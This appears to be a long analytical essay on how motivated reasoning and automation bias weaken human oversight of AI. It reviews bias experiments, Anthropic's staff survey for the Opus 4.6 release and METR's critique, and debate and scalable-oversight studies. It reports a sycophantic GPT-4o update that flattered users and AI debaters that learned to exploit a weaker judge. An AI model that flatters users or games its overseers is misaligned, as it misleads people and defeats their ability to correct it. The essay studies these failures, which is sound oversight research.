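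Wanting to be accurate helps, within limits. In experiments, participants who expected to have to justify their judgements reasoned more carefully and were less prone to several biases, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. People who want to be accurate can also still favour a particular conclusion. In one study, participants watched a discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, but also rated them more favourably. An overseer can therefore read the evidence carefully and still lean towards the answer they want.

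### How a modest discount changes the verdict

Bayes' rule describes how someone with no preference would combine evidence. They start from the prior odds that a system is dangerous and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and a weight *w* on each term can then represent motivated reasoning:

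ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ *wᵢ* ln(*LRᵢ*)

An impartial overseer gives every piece of evidence a weight of 1, while an overseer who hopes the system is safe gives warnings a lower weight. Suppose the prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Four warning signs each favour danger by 3 to 1, and two reassuring signs each favour safety by 3 to 1.

| How the overseer treats the evidence | Odds of danger | Probability |
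|---|---|---|
| Full weight on all six signs | 1/9 × 3⁴ ÷ 3² = 1 | 50% |
| Half weight on the four warnings | 1/9 × 3² ÷ 3² = 1/9 | 10% |
| Full weight, but stops after two warnings and two reassurances | 1/9 × 3² ÷ 3² = 1/9 | 10% |
| Twice as much of the same evidence, full weight | 1/9 × 3⁸ ÷ 3⁴ = 9 | 90% |
| Twice as much of the same evidence, half weight on the warnings | 1/9 × 3⁴ ÷ 3⁴ = 1/9 | 10% |

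The overseer who halves the warnings finishes exactly where they started, as if they had read nothing. Stopping early has the same effect, even though this overseer misjudged none of the items they read. The last two rows are the most worrying for oversight. Doubling the evidence takes an impartial overseer from 50% to 90% and leaves the other one at 10%, so more testing doesn't correct this kind of error. (It would if the warnings outnumbered the reassurances by more than two to one.)

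A colleague would have trouble spotting this bias. Halving the weight on a warning means treating a likelihood ratio of 3 as √3, or about 1.7, which is easy to defend for a single test. The overseer may also sincerely follow a rule such as "delay the release if the risk is above 20%" while their estimate of the risk slips below 20%, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

The model is crude, since it treats the signs as independent and few overseers put numbers on their evidence. It is still useful because it shows that experimenters have to measure whether people who see the same evidence reach different conclusions when only their interests differ.

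### Experiments that give people a side

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on a mock lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be the plaintiff or the defendant and gave both the same case materials. Before negotiating, each participant privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. In a case worth up to $100,000, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $14,500 higher than the defendants'. Pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle.

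In a later version, some participants learned their role only after reading the materials. Only 6% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, which fits Kunda's finding that an accuracy goal must be in place before people see the evidence if it is to reduce bias. They also describe a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards each compared their own district with others that supported their case. That evidence is weaker, because negotiators may choose convenient comparisons as a tactic without believing in them.

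Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to distinguish what people say for tactical reasons from what they believe. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same packet about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters told them to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 112 other people.

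| Agents' average private valuation | Working for the buyer | Working for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| First group | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Second group | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

Lying can't easily explain these gaps, because the agents stood to earn more by being accurate and their clients would never see the figure. The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the first group, the buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's. In the second group, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the panel, but only 25% were. A reviewer who discloses an interest and promises to correct for it would have the same difficulty judging how much to correct.

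How the agents were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. Even those on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from helping their client, leaned towards the client's side. Being on someone's side seems to be enough to cause this bias, so taking away an overseer's bonus might not remove it. Pay may still matter, though. The experiment had only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, did report differently when researchers changed who chose and paid them.

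Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases designed so that accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others (*p* = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

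The auditors had nothing to gain from the imaginary client, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Many were also nervous about their reputations because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after being convicted of obstructing justice. All of this should have reduced any bias, so the effect may be larger in real audits. But the result is only just statistically significant, and the experiment doesn't show what the auditors privately believed.

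### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

In the most realistic experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders. The researchers deceived some into believing they were consulting for the prosecution and others into believing they were consulting for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments, the PCL-R, which measures psychopathic traits, and the Static-99, which estimates the risk of reoffending.

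According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered experts free training in both instruments in return for a few hours of paid scoring at $100 a file. A retired lawyer then spent 15 minutes with the experts, posing as either the prosecutor or the defence lawyer. Only four of the experts guessed that the case wasn't real.

On the PCL-R, prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than defence experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in less than 3% of pairs. Courts tend to treat a score of 30 or more as a danger sign, so a six-point difference can matter a great deal to the offender.

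The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% without bias. The effect was smaller on the Static-99, which relies less on the scorer's judgement. Kunda's account predicts this, since a person counting facts has less to reinterpret.

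In real trials, experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which work they would accept in death-penalty cases. About 68% would work for either side or for the court, and 20% would accept none of it. The 9% who would refuse only the prosecution opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would refuse only the defence. Who agrees to serve can therefore bias a panel before any reviewer has met a client, and changing how reviewers are paid would not fix that.

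Later experiments have had less consistent results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students, fewer than the 206 they had planned for, an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Who hired the participants did not significantly change how credible they found the allegation (*p* = 0.060), but it did affect which evidence they called most important (*p* = 0.047). The two *p*-values are so close that neither result deserves much confidence. Otzipka and Volbert also mention that one earlier team produced the bias with letters of this kind, while another team using the same letters did not.

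Half of the participants used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work that uses a grid to compare each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. The method made no significant difference, perhaps because a person who favours one side can also favour it when filling in the grid. Participants hired by the defence found the case easier than those hired by the court, who had received a letter setting out both sides. A one-sided set of facts can make a case seem clear, which fits Kahneman and Klein's general warning about confidence.

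The strength of the evidence probably matters as well. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment in which McAuliff and Arter asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old. They varied which side had hired the specialist and how suggestive the interview was. According to Otzipka and Volbert, the specialists favoured their own side mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. The evidence is similarly ambiguous for many of the hardest questions about advanced AI systems, such as whether a low rate of misbehaviour in tests means anything.

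### Whether expertise protects

In the auditing experiment, neither age nor years of practice affected the results, and in the forensic one the gap was unrelated to the experts' experience or specialty. When Murrie's team sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, older experts named younger ones, newcomers named veterans, and public employees named private practitioners. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which forensic evaluators also saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. They suggested willpower and introspection as remedies, although the agents who misjudged their own bias by millions of dollars had also tried introspection.

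Expertise might even make motivated reasoning worse, because skilled reasoners are better at finding justifications. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that wishes can bias slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes susceptible. In his best-known test, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), he, Ellen Peters and two colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results for a new skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Although 223 is the largest number, only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the cream's users did worse.

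Other participants saw the same kind of table, but with cities instead of patients and a ban on carrying concealed handguns instead of the cream. Numerate participants did well on this version mostly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more about what the figures showed than less numerate ones did.

Persson, Andersson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), fixing their methods and analysis in advance, and did not confirm that numeracy widens the gap. The claim that skill makes people more biased is therefore doubtful. The weaker claim, that skill does not reliably protect against bias, doesn't depend on the stronger one, because the auditors and forensic experts were skilled and still showed bias.

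Kahan also has the best evidence that training can protect people from motivated reasoning. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), he and his colleagues gave 253 judges, along with lawyers, law students and members of the public, problems about how to interpret a statute. They varied legally irrelevant details to appeal to one political side or the other. Members of the public split along political lines, but the judges mostly did not. On contested risks outside the law, however, such as climate change, the judges divided much as the public did.

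This looks like the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe. Legal training teaches people which facts to ignore when reading a statute, and the habit doesn't seem to carry over to other subjects. A virologist may be similarly hard to sway on whether a laboratory protocol would work but much easier to sway on whether a model is safe enough to release, a question for which no comparable training exists. The judges' resistance may also be weak evidence of how experts respond to financial interests, since the judges had political sympathies but no client and nothing to gain from either answer.

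### When unequal weights are reasonable

In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), James Druckman and Mary McGrath raise the serious objection that people who want only the truth can still react differently to the same evidence if they trust its sources to different degrees. Someone who thinks climate scientists are unreliable should, given that view, change their mind less after reading a climate report. Most studies measure how people respond but don't establish what they wanted, so researchers can't use them to distinguish such a person from someone protecting a belief they like.

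In the model above, wishful and justified discounting can produce the same calculations and conclusions. An overseer who halves the weight on a warning out of hope gets a likelihood ratio of √3, or about 1.7. An overseer who knows that the test often gives false alarms might correctly judge the ratio to be only 1.7. Discounting is also correct when the warnings come from overlapping benchmarks.

The objection has some force against the handgun experiment. Researchers cannot assign political views at random, and a person's politics come with beliefs about whether gun laws work. It is sensible to check the arithmetic more carefully when a result seems implausible, and doing so would produce much of the pattern Kahan found.

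Random assignment to a side avoids most of the problem. Because chance alone decided who was a plaintiff and who was a defendant in the mock lawsuit, the two groups had, on average, the same prior beliefs and the same trust in the materials. The version that varied when participants learned their role provides even stronger evidence. A person's trust in a witness statement shouldn't depend on whether they learned their role before or after reading it, but the timing made a large difference to how many pairs settled.

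The other experiments separate the effect of taking a side from the effect of information less cleanly, because taking a side often brings information with it. Agents in the company sale had seen their client's valuation, which an impartial person could have treated as a clue. Moore and colleagues adjusted for the clients' valuations, and the effect of the role remained significant. Murrie's experts had spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who favoured one side, and a purely rational expert might have learned something from him. It is hard to see how anything said by a lawyer with an obvious interest could rationally justify changing a PCL-R score by several points, but the design doesn't rule that out. The letters in the study of German psychologists openly argued for one side, which makes that study the hardest of the three to interpret.

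Random assignment can show that incentives bias a group's judgement, but not whether they biased a particular overseer's. Staff who dismiss an outside evaluator's warning may be protecting a launch, or they may know that the test is broken. How they treated the same test when its results were good can help distinguish the two. If they accepted its reassuring scores for a year and began to question its design in the week the model failed, their doubts may still be correct, but distrust of the test probably isn't the only reason they dismissed the warning.

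## When a company's staff assess their own model

No one randomly assigns an AI company's staff to want a release or a delay, so evidence on how interests affect their judgement has to come from individual decisions. Companies seldom describe these decisions in enough detail to study. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is an exception, because the company published how its staff first answered the most important question about the model, and METR later examined the questionnaire.

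### Why Anthropic surveyed its staff

Anthropic's staff assessed whether Opus 4.6 could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company, a capability threshold Anthropic calls AI R&D-4. The company treats reaching this threshold as a warning that AI might soon speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace.

Anthropic had built automated tests for this purpose, and could rule the capability out as long as a model scored below their cutoffs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model exceeded most of these cutoffs. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. With experimental tooling, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup. On another set of tasks, modelled on the company's own research, it scored 0.613 against a cutoff of 0.6. Anthropic's *Risk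 Report* (2026) explains that the test's designer chose that cutoff by judgement.

High scores meant that the tests could no longer rule out the model replacing a researcher. They didn't show that it could, since the tests used self-contained tasks and the job involves weeks of ambiguous work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). They could answer that this was unlikely (a chance below 50%), that it was likely, or that the model could already do it.

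Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the staff who used Claude most. For this one, it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic saw a drawback in both approaches, because the heaviest users may have jobs unusually easy to automate, while lighter users may not know what the model can do. The new group reported smaller productivity gains than earlier groups, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor in most respects, so the lower figure probably reflects whom Anthropic surveyed.

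Anthropic expected a model that had crossed the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" from most or all parts of the company, but it did not decide in advance how many would be enough. Kunda's review suggests that people can more easily reach the answer they prefer when the standard is this loose.

### Sixteen answers and five follow-ups

At first, 11 of the 16 said that a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of those five had given inconsistent answers, such as calling the model a possible replacement for a researcher while doubting that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

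The system card gives both the first answers and the outcome of the follow-ups. The Risk Report, published later that month, gives only the outcome, which was that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* revealed in May that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it doesn't mean that this person answered no to the question about the threshold.

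The result therefore depends heavily on how one counts:

| Way of counting | Staff who thought the model could meet the threshold | Upper limit for comparable staff |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |
| After the follow-ups, with the missing answer as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| After the follow-ups, without the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| As Anthropic reported it | 0 of 16 | 17% |

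The last column is a 95% bound. If a share *p* of comparable staff think the model could meet the threshold, the chance that none of 16 says so is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. Even a result of 0 in 16 is therefore consistent with about one in six comparable staff disagreeing. The calculation treats the 16 as a random sample of staff, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

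A bigger sample would narrow that range but wouldn't fix the answer scale. If all 16 respondents believed the model had a 30% chance of replacing a researcher within three months, all 16 would have ticked "unlikely". The result would have been 0 in 16, even though every respondent put the risk of crossing the threshold at 30%.

Contacting the five was reasonable, given that some of their answers contradicted each other. The problem is that Anthropic checked only the answers that pointed towards danger. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think the model could meet the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people will then say yes, three of whom mean it. If the company questions those six and clears up every misunderstanding without applying pressure, the count falls to three. It should be four, but one person who meant yes is still recorded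 as a no. The follow-ups have brought the count closer to the truth, but any remaining error can only make the model look less capable.

Anthropic's standard was loose enough that it could probably have published 5 in 16 and reached the same conclusion, since five people aren't obviously "many affirmative responses" from most of the company. Publishing that figure would have made its claim weaker but easier to defend.

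### What METR objected to

METR considered the small sample and the one-sided follow-ups minor problems. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It worried more about the answer scale, for the reason given above, and about whether the staff were calibrated. Its own trial had made it sceptical of such surveys, because experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. It is, if anything, harder to estimate what a new model could do with tooling that doesn't exist yet than to judge one's own speed.

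The questionnaire's wording also favoured one answer. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the company's name for its next level of safeguards) and told staff at the start that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table whose heading described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR found it appropriate to mention the survey's purpose but thought that such wording might nudge people towards understating the model's capabilities. This could affect answers without anyone being dishonest, because an employee who was unsure between 45% and 55% knew which answer would make more work for their colleagues.

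METR also raised two objections to the argument built on the survey. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before other fields but wanted an argument for this, especially for weapons and hacking. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing the researchers. If people still chose the direction while AI ran and analysed all the experiments, progress might become dangerously fast even though every respondent had correctly answered "unlikely".

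METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own measurements of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, which helped but weren't enough on their own. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

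METR's agreement supports the February decision less than it might seem to, because part of METR's evidence came from months of experience with the model after Anthropic had released it. A reviewer with the same standards who had to decide before the release would not have had that evidence, and might have had to conclude that the case was unproven.

METR published two versions of its review. METR says the original criticised Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one. The updated version drops that point because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text to make clear that one person had never directly answered. METR also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest", because the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding. Without that word, the Risk Report made it sound as if staff had doubted the model even with large improvements. For future surveys, METR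 recommended neutral wording, more respondents and either an answer option such as "below 1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

### What Anthropic used next

By May 2026 Anthropic was also relying on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Comparison is an efficient way to clear a weaker model, and it probably involves less guesswork than a survey. But the strongest model still has to be assessed some other way, and any mistake in that assessment carries over to every model cleared by comparison with it.

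Anthropic also reworded its thresholds, giving more detailed definitions in its risk report of August 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the new definition for automated research harder to parse but acceptable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, a stronger model that it doesn't plan to release, than it had been in earlier risk reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Some measures therefore still show progress, but somebody has to decide what score would amount to replacing a researcher.

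Newer tests may also depend on the models they are meant to assess. In February, Anthropic staff working under time pressure used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic thought the danger was small in this case but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand.

### Uneasy testers and satisfied users

In April 2025, OpenAI gave measurements more weight than staff impressions when it decided to launch an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the automated tests looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update on 25 April.

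The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and described the launch as the wrong call.

The testers' warning was vaguer than it looks in hindsight. They had complained mostly about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for. But the user data were weaker evidence than they appeared. People tend to like being agreed with, so a better model and a more flattering one would both have scored well, and a good score could hardly distinguish them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so much the same kind of approval was used to train the model and to evaluate it. OpenAI suspects that adding these ratings weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check.

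OpenAI responded by allowing behavioural problems to block a launch even when the user data are good and the only evidence of the problems is qualitative. This gives testers' impressions more weight, but someone still has to decide how uneasy a tester must be to justify blocking a launch.

In seven lawsuits filed in California state courts in November 2025, plaintiffs make a more serious accusation about the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google to market, and released the model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. These are allegations by people seeking damages, but if a court upheld them, they would be much stronger evidence of motive than OpenAI's own account, which describes a mistake in weighing evidence and not a decision to ignore it.

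### What such decisions reveal about motive

The likelihood ratio from the previous section can also be applied to the question of whether a company's interests have biased its staff.

METR found two reporting errors in the Risk Report's account of the survey, the missing answer and the missing "modest", and both made the case for safety look stronger. An error by unbiased staff would favour their employer about half the time, while an error by completely biased staff would always do so. Each error therefore multiplies the odds of bias by at most two, and the pair by at most four. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 2 that the staff were biased could end up no higher than 2 to 1. Even 2 to 1 is too high, because the errors may share a cause and a reviewer checking a safety argument looks hardest for overstatement.

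Anthropic also had less at stake in the Opus 4.6 assessment than the effort spent on the survey suggests. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to apply a security standard it already applied and to write a report on the model's sabotage risk. It had already promised to write that report anyway, so that compliance wouldn't depend on a subjective judgement. In the system card, Anthropic also describes the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". A team set on a reassuring verdict would have had little reason to write that, or to publish the survey results of 11, 3 and 2.

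Another decision that month is harder to interpret. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that on 24 February Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Less than three weeks earlier, the company had written that near-future models would probably cross the research threshold. Its argument against pausing on its own may be right, but Anthropic could equally have made that argument when it made the promise, and it acted on the argument when keeping the promise might soon have become expensive. But a company has little reason to re-examine such a promise until it is about to matter, so an honest change of mind would probably have come at the same time.

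Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when a particular breach seems harmless, because people rushing towards a release will rationalise. Even so, he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. In his earlier *Claude Opus 4.6*, he wrote that releasing the model was correct but that the process behind the release was breaking down.

Some decisions went against the companies' apparent interests. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Axios attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's arguments still supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it was less certain of them. Motivated reasoning would have led to the opposite choice. Senior people had argued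 on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so the outcome wasn't a formality. But the new rating didn't slow the company's development as a whole, so it is only weak evidence that staff would issue a warning that did.

OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra was probably more expensive. Axios reported in August that the company could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. The delay shows that a company's own assessment can hold back a product, but not that its staff had set commercial interests aside. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, and a further incident would have been costly in itself. Caution therefore also served OpenAI's commercial interests, and the harder cases are those where the two conflict.

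A company could learn more about its own bias by randomly giving half its staff Anthropic's original wording and the other half a neutral version, with anonymous answers and a full range of percentages. Any difference beyond chance would come from the questionnaire, not the model. Sixteen people are far too few for this experiment. If 30% of staff would report a dangerous capability on the neutral form and 15% on the original, the company would need roughly 120 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

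## How non-experts judge AI systems, with and without AI help

A company's staff work with its model every day, but board members, officials and citizen panellists usually don't. The model may also have far more knowledge than they do of subjects such as virology or hacking. They can question the model or use another AI system to check it, but they then have to decide when to believe the answers. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how people can supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do.

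A known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can combine with confirmation bias when someone who expects a model to be right looks mainly for evidence that it is.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell when an AI model is wrong. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model for about seven minutes, and answered again. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine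 the model, such as restarting the conversation to see whether its responses changed.

Participants got 55% right on their own, barely better than guessing, and 71% after talking to the model. They would have got 75% by accepting everything it said. (Recchia and colleagues give the 75% figure for GPT-4 in one place but say that participants talked to the older GPT-3.5, so the comparison may not be exact.)

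The average combines two opposite effects. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. The overall score then implies that participants were right on about 82% of the questions the model had got right. They corrected 72 of its errors but replaced about 100 of its correct answers with wrong ones. They would have scored higher by accepting every answer, but they would then have caught no errors. Questioning the model was worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

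In 20 of the 72 cases, the correction owed little to the questioner because the model supported the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. That method would fail against a model whose false answers were consistent with each other.

Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they began questioning it. They moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when it was wrong. The arguments therefore seem to have helped in the cases that matter most to an overseer, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Overall, these participants were right 73% of the time, against 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. Their stated probabilities scored slightly worse, because people can score well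 by trusting a model that is right three times in four.

The chance to earn a bonus made no detectable difference. Half of the participants knew they could earn £6 if an AI system that imitated their questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on new questions, but nobody earned it. The bonus was small and depended on something participants could hardly control, so this was a weak test of whether paying overseers for accuracy helps.

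The second study gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. They read GPT-4's answer, again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4's research questions may just have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions with no AI help also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study, while another two did little better than chance.

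Online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the argument. A wrong legal answer can cite three real rules and misapply one, so someone who looks up the rules will find support for all three.

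Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Online sources may also mislead people on the questions that a language model gets wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare these participants with a large group who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer first.

### When people and AI do better together

Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more hopeful results. People who could talk to a model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People may therefore have done better by answering what they knew and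 deferring to the model on the rest, rather than by cross-examining it.

A person using this strategy can score higher than the model without any skill at judging its answers. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 75% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 82.5%. Suppose a later model correctly answers every question the person can answer, but still gets 75% right overall. The person can no longer correct any of the model's errors, so the pair also gets 75%.

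People also talk for longer about harder questions, so the length of a conversation is weak evidence of how they reached their answer. The pattern did not appear on a reading comprehension test, where people with a model had also done better than people or the model alone, so deference can explain at most part of the original result.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Together they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but they usually did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI. Working together also tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no average loss, so the overall result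 may not apply to newer systems.

Oversight is a decision task in which the AI often has more knowledge than the overseer, and combining human and AI judgement is least promising in such tasks. The usual remedy is to let the better party decide alone, but an overseer can't find out whether a system is trustworthy by deferring to it.

### Debate between AI systems

The main proposed aid is debate, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. Two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each copy points out mistakes in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

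Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters wrote three rounds of arguments, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after talking to the adviser. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate.

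The verified quotations probably helped a great deal, because a debater who invents a line from the story gets caught immediately. Overseers asking about a model's aims have no such text to check.

Later experiments used questions closer to ordinary disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgements than a single adviser did, both among people who started with mainstream views and among sceptics.

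In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden text, and about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic.

| Human judges | Without help | After one AI adviser | After an AI debate |
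|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, adviser group | 51% | 49% | – |
| Carro and colleagues, debate group | 41% | – | 58% |

The debate group's rise from 41% to 58% is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. The group started ten points below the adviser group before either had seen any arguments. If its members had only been guessing, a second round of guesses would have brought them back to about 50%. The final scores, 58% for the debate group and 49% for the adviser group, are a better guide. They suggest a modest gain that still leaves the judge wrong about two times in five. The judges' confidence was informative, since those who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 74% of the time.

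Debate has also failed in several tests that Carro and colleagues review. In early experiments with reading-comprehension questions, short debates did not make judges more accurate. When debaters knew nothing the judge didn't, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 experiment trained debaters to win over a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

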